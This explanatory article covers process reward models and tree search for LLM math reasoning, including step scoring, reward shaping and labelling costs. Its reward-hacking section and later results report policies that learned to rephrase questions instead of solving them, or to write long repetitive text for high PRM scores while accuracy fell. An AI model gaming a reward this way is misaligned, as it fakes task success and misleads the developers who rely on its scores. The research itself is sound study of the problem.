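# Dense reward design, computational cost and reward hacking in search-based LLM reasoning

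## What search over reasoning steps is, and why it needs a score for each step

Search over reasoning steps is a way to solve problems with large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Ordinarily such a model writes one solution from start to finish, and an early mistake tends to make the later steps wrong too. A search procedure has the model write several possible next steps, scores the resulting partial solutions, and uses further computing on those with the best scores. The scores usually come from a second model trained for the purpose. Developers also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Much of the published work concerns mathematics, because answers there are easy to check.

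### A solution as a path through a tree

The example here is a word problem from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026). Tom buys three pairs of shoes at 40 dollars each and two shirts at 20 dollars each, and a coupon takes 10% off the total. A correct solution has five lines: the shoes cost 120 dollars, the shirts cost 40, the total is 160, the discount is 16, and Tom pays 144.

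Each line is a *step*, the unit that a scoring model rates. The problem and the steps written so far form a *prefix*. The language model that writes the steps is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used this set-up, with each step as one action. Because the policy samples text with some randomness, the same prefix can continue in many ways, and these continuations form a tree. The problem is the root, each prefix is a node, each step is a branch, and each finished solution is a leaf.

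After "the shoes cost 120 dollars", for instance, the policy might turn to the shirts, or it might apply the discount first and write that the shoes now cost 108. The early discount still gives the correct total, 108 + 36 = 144, as long as the shirts get their 10% off later. A prefix is *viable* if it can still lead to a correct answer, so both of these are viable. But the early discount makes a mistake more likely, because the policy might forget to discount the shirts and end at 148.

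The *value* of a prefix captures this difference. It is the probability that a given policy $\pi$ reaches a correct answer from a given prefix $s$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid s, \pi)$$

The same prefix has a higher value under a stronger policy. Value is usually estimated with *rollouts*, which are completions that the policy samples from the prefix. Suppose that 8 of 10 rollouts from "the shoes cost 120 dollars" end at 144, but only 5 of 10 do so after the early discount. The estimated values are 0.8 and 0.5, so the *progress* of the discount step (its *advantage*, in the older term) is −0.3. Papers use these terms differently. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) gives a state value 1 if any continuation leads to a correct solution and 0 otherwise, which is viability in the sense above.

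An *outcome reward* is given once, for the finished solution. It is *verifiable* if a rule or program computes it, for example by comparing the last line with the correct answer, 144, or by running a proof checker. A *step reward* is given after every step, and a learned model that supplies one is a *process reward model* (PRM). Training problems and benchmarks usually have an answer key, but a new question from a user does not, so even its finished solution needs a learned score unless another check is available.

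### Where the score enters

The simplest procedure, best-of-N, hardly uses the tree. The policy writes N complete solutions independently, and the procedure returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. The scoring model can be a PRM, but its step scores then have to be combined into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Xiao and Zhu take the lowest score or the average. For a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is about 0.41, the minimum 0.5 and the average 0.77. Under any of these rules, the scores are used only after the policy has finished writing, so they can only affect which solution is returned.

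Beam search uses the score at every step. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the policy writes N candidates for the first step, a PRM scores them, and the procedure keeps the best N/M. The policy then writes M continuations of each remaining candidate, which brings the number back to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or 40 rounds have passed.

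With N = 4 and M = 2, the four opening steps for Tom's problem might be that the shoes cost $120, the shirts cost $40, one pair of shoes costs $36 after the discount, and five items at $40 cost $200. The search keeps two of these. If the PRM gives the discounted pair a low score, the search permanently drops that route, even though it also leads to the correct answer, 144. Lookahead search, a variant, has the policy write up to k more steps before the PRM gives its score, then assigns that score to the step being evaluated.

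Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a branch that it left earlier. It grows the tree over many iterations, each with four phases. In *selection*, the search moves from the root to the edge of the existing tree, choosing one branch at each node. In *expansion*, the policy writes new steps there. *Evaluation* estimates how good a new prefix is, using a rollout or a learned score. *Updating*, also called backpropagation, uses the result to adjust the average result and visit count of every node on the path back to the root.

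The choice during selection has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the search has barely tried. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, use a standard rule and pick the step $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c)}}$$

Here $Q$ estimates the future reward of taking step $a$ from prefix $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N(c)$ is the number of visits to the node $c$ that $a$ leads to, and $w$ sets the weight on exploration. In an example where $w = 1$ and $Q$ is the average result so far, the search has visited a prefix ten times. Eight visits went to the shirts step, with an average result of 0.75, and two went to the early discount, with an average of 0.5. The rule gives the shirts step 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 and the discount 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the search tries the discount again.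 If that attempt fails, the discount's average drops to 0.33 and its total to 1.23. The shirts step now has a higher total, 1.30, so the search tries it next.

MCTS designs differ in when they need a score. Cinquin and colleagues run every rollout to a final answer and use the PRM to score only the finished solution. Hao and colleagues reward individual steps, and one of their rewards is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct.

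### Sparse and dense rewards

Best-of-N works well if the policy fairly often gets a whole solution right, but this becomes less likely as solutions get longer. Suppose a policy takes each step correctly with probability 0.8 and never recovers from an error. It solves a five-step problem about one time in three and a thirty-step problem about one time in 800. Sampling complete solutions to the longer problem would therefore take about 24,000 steps per success on average. With a perfect check after every step, the policy could rewrite each bad step until it was right, and would need about 38 steps on average. No learned score is perfect, and real policies sometimes recover from errors, but the size of this difference makes a dense reward attractive.

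The difficulty in training is *credit assignment*, which means dividing responsibility for a result among the steps that led to it. If the policy finds the right total of 160 dollars but then applies the discount to the shoes alone and ends at 148, an outcome reward of zero penalizes the sound steps along with the faulty one. It takes many samples to reveal which step was wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes many rule-based rewards for this, and adds that such rewards only work on problems with accessible answers. Lightman and colleagues explain that labels up to the first mistake carry the same information as an outcome label when the solution is correct, and also give the position of the error when it is incorrect.

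An outcome reward can also reinforce bad reasoning. A policy might misread the shirts' price of 20 dollars as 20%, add 24 (20% of 120) to the 120 dollars for the shoes, and get 144. That matches the answer key, so the solution counts as correct, and training on it reinforces the misreading.

### From board games to mathematics

The combination of search with a learned score comes from game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated positions using features handwritten by experts. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), MCTS with random rollouts reached amateur strength in Go and then stalled until AlphaGo added learned networks for choosing moves and valuing positions, and defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues,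 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned to estimate a position's value solely from the final results of games against itself, scored as −1, 0 or +1. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and lost none of their 100 games.

So a model can learn a good dense score from a sparse reward. This is easier in games than in written reasoning, because the rules of a game define every legal move and determine who has won. A language model has no list of possible next sentences and, on a new question, nothing that determines whether its answer is correct.

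Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of step and outcome supervision in mathematics, using grade-school word problems. Without reward models, final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with training on human-written solutions. The reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on answers made a faulty step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step feedback. These reasoning error rates are noisy because the human raters often disagreed.

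Lightman and colleagues did find that step supervision improved final answers on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps, and the resulting PRM, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat both an outcome-trained scorer and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Because the two scorers had been trained on different data, the group also ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods. The large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, and step supervision again gave better results.

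These results all come from best-of-N, however. They show that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, but not whether the same judge can help choose the steps of an unfinished one. Uesato and colleagues tried choosing step by step in early experiments, and final-answer error rose by 1–2%.

Tree search with language models arrived the same year. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Without search, about 60% of attempts could no longer succeed after the first step. With search, GPT-4 rated each partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the five best were kept at every step. This raised the success rate over 100 games from 4% to 74%. A fairer comparison gives the method without search 100 tries per game and counts any success, which brings it to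 49%. The game suits tree search unusually well because a solution has only three steps and the remaining numbers often show whether 24 is out of reach. Later results have been mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both step rewards and tree search for its R1 reasoning model and abandoned them.

### Reward hacking

A learned score is a proxy, a stand-in for the thing its designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the risk. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

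$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Their example is a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

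A crude step score fails in the same way. Suppose a PRM gives one point for each correct step and the system adds up the points. The five-line solution to Tom's problem gets five points, while a text that repeats "the shoes cost 120 dollars" ten times gets ten without answering the question.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that choose actions probabilistically, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is short when a policy may choose randomly between two plans at the start. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and mixtures of the two cover every level of reward in between. Any other policy matches one mixture on the first reward and one on the second. If those mixtures differed, a mixture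 halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, making the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

Over a finite set of policies, some imperfect proxies are unhackable, under a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. Training shifts a language model's probabilities by small amounts, which is closer to the case where all policies are allowed, although no network can represent every possible policy. Search has a similar effect without changing the network, because the steps it keeps follow a different distribution from the steps the policy writes.

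Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts any reversal, including ones that no training run would encounter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Verifiable outcome rewards leave less room for hacking because a program computes them. A learned PRM reintroduces the opportunity for hacking at every step, an objection that *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises against PRMs in general.

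Anyone who builds such a system therefore has to define a good step and find enough labelled examples to train a model to recognise one. The search also has to improve the results enough to justify the computation used to generate and score branches that are later discarded. The score will be wrong for some steps, and both search and training tend to favour steps that it rates too highly.

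## Deciding what a step score should measure

The designers of a process reward model (PRM) have to decide what each step's score should mean, and where they choose to end a step limits their options.

### Where a step ends

Most systems end a step at a line break, which is easy for a program to find. *PACR* (2025), whose training method is discussed below, also starts a new step after a full stop. But line breaks depend on layout, so one policy may put three calculations on a line while another spreads one equation over two. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends, and that PRMs sometimes give valid partial steps low scores only because the text was split in an awkward place.

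Line breaks also seldom coincide with the points where a policy is uncertain. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at the 2% of tokens (words or parts of words) to which the policy gave the lowest probabilities as it generated them. In mathematical solutions, only 2.7% of these tokens were line breaks, and about a fifth were inside mathematical expressions. In computer programs, 80% were in comments, mostly where the model was planning its next lines.

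When used to choose individual tokens, a PRM trained on these steps raised one policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 77.1% to 79.5%, while two PRMs trained on line-break steps lowered it slightly. This test favours AdaptiveStep because it requires scores at the kind of position found in AdaptiveStep's training data. When the PRMs were used to choose among 64 finished solutions, the position of the scores hardly mattered. Moving the scores to five random positions changed accuracy by little more than a percentage point at most, and raised it in one of four cases.

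Low confidence may also be a poor guide to which steps matter. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) tested whether token-level uncertainty, text features or simple classifiers on the model's internal states could identify key steps. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random key step above a random ordinary one, ranged from 0.51 to 0.66. Chance is 0.5, and Fan puts the practical minimum at 0.75. The same experiments do support using units longer than a token, because the variance in how often continuations succeeded was 1.5 to 3.9 times as large across segments as across tokens.

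Using a fixed number of tokens per step also prevents step length from biasing the scores. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, Chegini and Feizi (2026) had a large language model rate a small model's steps by the average log-probability it gave to their tokens. Longer steps scored higher even though the average divides by length, so a search over natural steps would favour long-winded candidates. Trained PRMs also have this length bias, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, which describes one method that corrects it with an explicit length penalty.

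Chegini and Feizi's best version subtracts the small model's average from the large model's. With this score and chunks of 20 to 50 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model guided by a 32-billion-parameter one solved 69.6% of MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for a search over natural steps with a trained 72-billion-parameter PRM. On Minerva Math, the chunk-based search solved 39.0% and the PRM search 32.4%. The two methods differed in both the scorer and the step boundaries, so we can't tell how much each affected the results. Accuracy changed little between chunks of 10 and 20 tokens, or up to 50 on MATH, but fell sharply when one chunk covered the whole solution.

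An equal-length chunk may stop mid-sentence. A fragment such as "the two shirts cost" is neither right nor wrong, but it still has a value because a policy can complete it. Scoring correctness requires steps that contain whole statements. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compromises by giving each step a token budget and then cutting at the next line break.

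### Correctness, value and progress

A step score can stand for whether the step is correct, for the value of the prefix that it leads to, or for the progress it made. Take Tom's shoes and shirts again. Suppose the policy has written that the shoes cost 120 dollars, and that the value is now 0.80. Four possible next steps would score as follows, with made-up values:

| Next step | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress |
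|---|---|---|---|
| The shirts cost 40 dollars | Yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| The shoes cost 120 dollars (again) | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |
| With the discount, the shoes cost 108 dollars | Yes | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| The shirts cost 60 dollars | No | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The false step keeps a value of 0.40 because the policy may notice the slip and correct it.

Correctness is the easiest of these for a person to judge, and it stays the same when the policy changes. But it gives the same score to a step that solves part of the problem, a step that adds nothing and a step that makes a later mistake more likely. As Liu and colleagues note, a logically correct step is not necessarily more likely to lead to a correct answer. Value distinguishes these steps, but it combines a step's merit with that of everything before it, so the repeated sentence about the shoes still gets 0.80 even though its progress is zero.

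Some PRMs measure both correctness and the chance of eventual success. BiRM and DuaShepherd, two models in Liu and colleagues' survey, have a separate output for each.

Estimating value usually takes many rollouts. *PACR* uses a proxy that takes less compute. It appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" to the prefix and measures the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer. This works only in training, where the answer is known. It also measures something narrower than value, because a policy can have a sound plan and still be unable to give the answer immediately.

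*Stepwise Penalization* starts from a similar quantity, the log-probability $\ell_k$ of the correct answer after $k$ steps, but rewards a step only if it beats every earlier one:

$$r_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

Suppose the probability of the answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, falls to 0.3 and returns to 0.5. An ordinary progress score credits the last step for the recovery. This rule gives that step no credit, so a policy cannot earn credit by lowering the probability and then restoring it.

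These definitions may all fail on a given task. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that split solutions at sentences, line breaks and explicit step tags, and took scores from a language-model judge, the values of intermediate variables and measures of uncertainty. None of these methods gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Where a plausible signal existed, it differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference.

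### When a beam has to drop a prefix

The difference between value and progress matters most when a search can keep only a few candidates. Suppose a beam search must choose between two prefixes. The latest step lowered the first prefix's value from 0.60 to 0.55 and raised the second's from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value keeps the first prefix, even though its latest step made it worse.

Adding progress with a weight $\alpha$ can reverse the order. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are

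$$0.55 + 0.5 \times (-0.05) = 0.525 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.60$$

so the search keeps the prefix that has just improved. It does so for any $\alpha$ above 0.2.

If the policy were only going to finish one of the two solutions, the prefix at 0.55 would be the better choice. But the search keeps sampling and choosing steps, and a beam ranked by value alone tends to fill up with continuations of whichever prefix looked best early on. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe this as a trade-off between exploiting good prefixes and exploring others in *Rewarding Progress*, where their own example has the same changes of −0.05 and +0.20. They accept that the trade-off will not matter on every problem, or with an unlimited beam. They also found that value plus progress predicted the final result with fewer errors than value alone, especially in the early steps.

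Their more basic objection to scoring steps by correctness is that a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even mistaken steps on the way to an answer. They therefore want step rewards that raise the chance of a correct final answer, whether or not each step is correct.

### Measuring progress with a second policy

Write $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ for the value, under some policy $\mu$, of the prefix that results from adding step $a$ to prefix $s$. The progress of the step is then

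$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Setlur and colleagues call $\mu$ the *prover*, and their central proposal is that it should differ from the policy $\pi$ that writes the steps. They score each step with

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

and they call the learned model that predicts $A^{\mu}$ a *process advantage verifier* (PAV).

The policy's own progress would add nothing in reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the probability of each step in proportion to its score, and with $\mu = \pi$ the score becomes

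$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\pi}(s,a) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \alpha V^{\pi}(s)$$

The last term is the same for every step the policy could take from $s$. Because the probabilities of those steps add up to one, a bonus or penalty applied equally to all of them cancels out of the average gradient. This leaves the gradient for the outcome reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

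A different prover helps only if its chance of success depends on the step. A very strong prover solves the problem from almost any prefix, so its value stays near 1, while a very weak one fails from almost any prefix, so its value stays near 0. In both cases the step barely changes the value, so measured progress is about zero.

Best-of-$K$ provers illustrate the effect. A best-of-$K$ prover makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is correct, so a value of $Q$ under the original policy becomes $1-(1-Q)^K$. If a step raises the original policy's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20, it raises the prover's chance from 0.34 to 0.59 with $K=4$. This gain of 0.25 makes the good step stand out more. With $K=32$, the prover's chance rises from 0.97 to almost 1, a gain of only 0.03.

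Widely spread scores don't help if the prover gives high scores to the wrong steps. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one training update, assuming exact values and a small learning rate. The bound rises with the variance of $A^{\mu}$ across the steps the policy takes, and falls when $A^{\mu}$ and $A^{\pi}$ strongly disagree. A prover weaker than the policy can still provide high variance without strong disagreement.

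They first tried the idea on a toy task in which the policy had to write a hidden sequence of five numbers and got a reward only for the complete sequence. The policy started at 5 on their scale of strength. With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Provers helped only if their strength was between 8 and 15.

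The main experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search with PAVs was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The paper's abstract reports that it was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but the results section reports 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. Because this comparison changes both the search method and the score, a comparison with beam search guided by value alone better isolates the effect of the progress term. In that comparison, PAVs were 8 times as compute-efficient.

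The choice of prover had the predicted effect. For the 2B policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32, and for the 27B policy, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself. In reinforcement learning, PAV rewards were 5 to 6 times more sample-efficient than outcome rewards and gave over 6% higher accuracy. The 2B model was the best prover there for both the 2B and the 9B policy, although each policy overtook it within a few updates. When the step reward was instead a strong prover's value $Q^{\mu}$, the policies learned to rephrase the question and never solved it, because the prover could succeed from a restated question and so the restatement earned a high score.

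### Which extra rewards leave the goal unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers have long added rewards for progress, a practice known as *shaping*, and have long known that a learner may collect the extra rewards and neglect the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form of extra reward that is safe. Choose any function $\Phi$, the *potential*, that assigns a number to each state. For every move from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

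$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards, often 1 in work on reasoning. Any policy that is optimal with the added reward is then also optimal without it. The theorem has a converse: unless one knows more about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this converse to cases where certain facts about the environment are known.

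When $\gamma = 1$, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel, so the extra rewards along a path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A path that returns to its starting point therefore earns nothing extra, so shaping gives no incentive to loop (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). If the potential is also the same at every possible end point, all complete solutions to a problem get the same total bonus, and their ranking cannot change. Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with better or worse value estimates.

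Progress has exactly this form, with the prover's value as the potential. A finished solution has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so for a problem $x$ and outcome $R$ the progress of all the steps adds up to

$$\sum_{h} A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = R - V^{\mu}(x)$$

If the prover solves Tom's problem 60% of the time, every correct solution receives a total of +0.4 and every incorrect one −0.6, whatever steps it took. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. Under this rule, the expected progress from a step onwards is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$. The prover's term is again the same for every step available at $s$, so even a carefully chosen prover can only reduce the noise in training, not change the average direction.

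Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own progress. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \alpha \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The prefixes $s_h$ come from $\pi'$, the policy before the update, and the gradient treats them as fixed. A step gets no credit for the later progress it makes possible, so the sum no longer reduces to the outcome.

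With this score, the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. Suppose one step gives the policy a 60% chance of success and leaves the prover's value unchanged, while another gives a 50% chance and raises the prover's value by 0.10. With $\alpha = 3$, the weight that worked best for training the 9B model, the first step scores 0.6 and the second 0.8, so training favours the step that is less likely to succeed. This is why the prover must not disagree too much with the policy. The best weights for search were much lower, 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.2 for the 27B model.

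### Errors that a later step corrects

Suppose the policy writes that the shirts cost 60 dollars, then adds "No, two shirts at 20 dollars cost 40", and ends at the right total of 144. A correctness score gives the false line a zero, and the whole solution also gets zero if the system multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest. Value might fall from 0.80 to 0.40 at the false line and rise to 0.90 after the correction, but it would hardly fall under a policy that reliably catches such slips. A reader who wants every line to be true would still prefer the correctness score, but a search for the right answer would lose a good solution by using it.

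*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still uses human correctness labels, but trains its Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM) on pairs of neighbouring steps merged into one as well as on single steps. Each merged pair takes the label of its second step, so a wrong step followed by a right one counts as positive and the reverse counts as negative. Neutral steps are treated as wrong. During search, the model still scores one step at a time.

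In all four combinations, the merged pair takes the label of its second step. The extra examples therefore teach the model to accept a bad step followed by a good one. But the rule doesn't require the second step to correct the first. If the first step contains an error and an annotator marks a sound but unrelated second step as positive, the pair is labeled positive even though the error remains.

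The group tested HRM with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy. HRM and an ordinary PRM chose among N candidates at every step, while an outcome reward model chose among N whole solutions. As N rose from 2 to 24, accuracy with HRM rose from 72.2% to 80.0%, accuracy with the PRM fell from 70.0% to 57.7%, and accuracy with the outcome model rose from 62.2% to 63.3%. All these accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of about 90 problems. The gap between HRM and the PRM would then be two problems at N = 2 and about twenty at N = 24, and the larger gap is hard to attribute to chance.

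The PRM looks less fragile in a second set of experiments, where Wang and colleagues replaced the human labels with automatic ones from tree search and ended steps at an explicit "Step" marker instead of at the end of a formula. For the same policy, accuracy with the PRM now rose with N, reaching 70.0% at N = 512, compared with 72.2% with HRM. With a smaller policy, HRM led by 73.6% to 68.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and by less than one point on GSM8K. Merging steps still helped, but the earlier collapse must have depended partly on the labels or the step boundaries.

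Conditional reward modelling (CRM), from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changes the target itself. The model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ takes the solution into a *wrong state*, given that no earlier step has done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. The probability that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps, and the reward for step $t$, are

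$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr), \qquad r_t = \log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

If three steps have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.50, $S$ falls to 0.98, 0.93 and 0.47, and the rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.69. The rewards are never positive, so a policy cannot raise its total by repeating correct statements.

Under this definition, an error that can still be corrected is not a wrong state, so it should carry only a small penalty. But $S(t)$ can never rise. If CRM assigns the false line about the shirts an error probability of 0.5, the later correction cannot restore $S(t)$, whereas a value estimate could recover. CRM therefore has to predict, when the error occurs, whether the solution can still be corrected.

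Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from the shaping theorem, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. The rewards for a solution of $T$ steps therefore add up to $\log S(T)$, the model's own estimate of whether the answer is right. The sum for progress above uses true values, so its total depends on the actual outcome. Here, if no rule checks the answers, training pushes up the estimate itself, and the theorem does not guard against errors in that estimate.

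CRM learns from whether each solution succeeded and, for failures, the position of the first wrong state. Without the positions, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.0% to 38.2% as the number of solutions to choose from rose from 8 to 128. With all of them, it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. An ordinary PRM with the same base model and training data reached 54.6% at 128 solutions. CRM's lead was larger in beam search, where the model has to compare prefixes that took different routes. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, CRM reached 64.1% and the PRM 60.1%, but with Llama3.1-8B the two were within two points of each other.

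The largest differences came in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on CRM rewards alone gave 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 71.6% for PRM rewards and 76.2% for a rule that checked final answers. With PRM rewards, the policy learned to write long, repetitive text that earned high rewards while its accuracy fell. With CRM rewards, phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy rose. This is consistent with a reward that leaves room for corrections, but the timing alone does not show that checking caused the improvement. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved 13 (43.3%) when trained on CRM rewards alone, 9 (30.0%) with the answer check alone, and 10 (33.3%) with both.

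## Labelling steps and what the labels cost

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps are labelled. People can label the steps, or software can do it using rollouts, a second language model or a calculator. These methods differ in price and in what they measure, so two PRMs trained on the same solutions but with different labelling methods can learn different things.

### Human marking

The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues used to train their PRM. It has 800,000 step labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea, so that developers could decide later how to count them. The problems included 4,500 of the 5,000 in the MATH test set, and the other 500 became the MATH500 benchmark.

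The group had the markers label "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the group's smaller experiment, where the large PRM supplied the labels, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the selecting model between rounds should have helped further, but training became unstable and the results were no better.

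All the labelled solutions in PRM800K came from one GPT-4-based policy, so the labels may be less useful for judging another policy's solutions. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found that a PRM trained on their automatically labelled data judged LLaMA models' MATH solutions better than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to the policy mismatch and to their dataset being four times as large.

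### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* replaces human annotators with rollouts. A language model called the *completer* writes $N$ rollouts from each step, and a program checks their answers against the answer key. If $c$ of them are correct, the *soft* label is $c/N$, an estimate of the step's value. The *hard* label is 1 if any rollout is correct and 0 if none is.

This needs no markers, but it does need a lot of computing. Take a ten-step solution with 8 rollouts after each step. A rollout after step 1 has to write the remaining 90% of a solution, one after step 2 the remaining 80%, and so on. No rollout is needed after step 10, which already gives the answer. In units of one full solution, the total is

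$$8 \times (0.9 + 0.8 + \dots + 0.1) = 8 \times 4.5 = 36$$

Labelling a solution of $M$ equal steps with $k$ rollouts per step takes as much computation as generating $k(M-1)/2$ full solutions. Shao and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with 8 rollouts per step. If these solutions averaged ten steps, labelling them took as much computation as generating about 16 million more. They list this computation as a limitation, though they consider human marking much more expensive.

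A PRM trained on the labels picked correct MATH500 solutions 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points more often than an outcome reward model when choosing among 256 solutions per problem from each of three policies. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the outcome model raised it to 31.3%.

### Searching for the first error

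If training only needs labels up to the first error, most of those rollouts are unnecessary. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, the first error must come later; if none does, it probably came earlier. The search then repeats on the remaining half.

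Suppose the error is in step 7 of 10. Some rollouts from step 5 succeed, none from step 7 does, and some from step 6 do, which leaves step 7 as the culprit. With 8 rollouts each time, the cost is

$$8 \times (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 9.6$$

solution lengths instead of 36. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, the average is about 14 and the worst case about 21. The saving grows with length, because the number of places to test rises with $\log M$ instead of $M$. A 100-step solution would cost 396 solution lengths by the full method and less than 56 by binary search.

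OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for further errors. It chooses which rollout $r$ from prefix $s$ to examine using a bonus for rarely visited prefixes and the score

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

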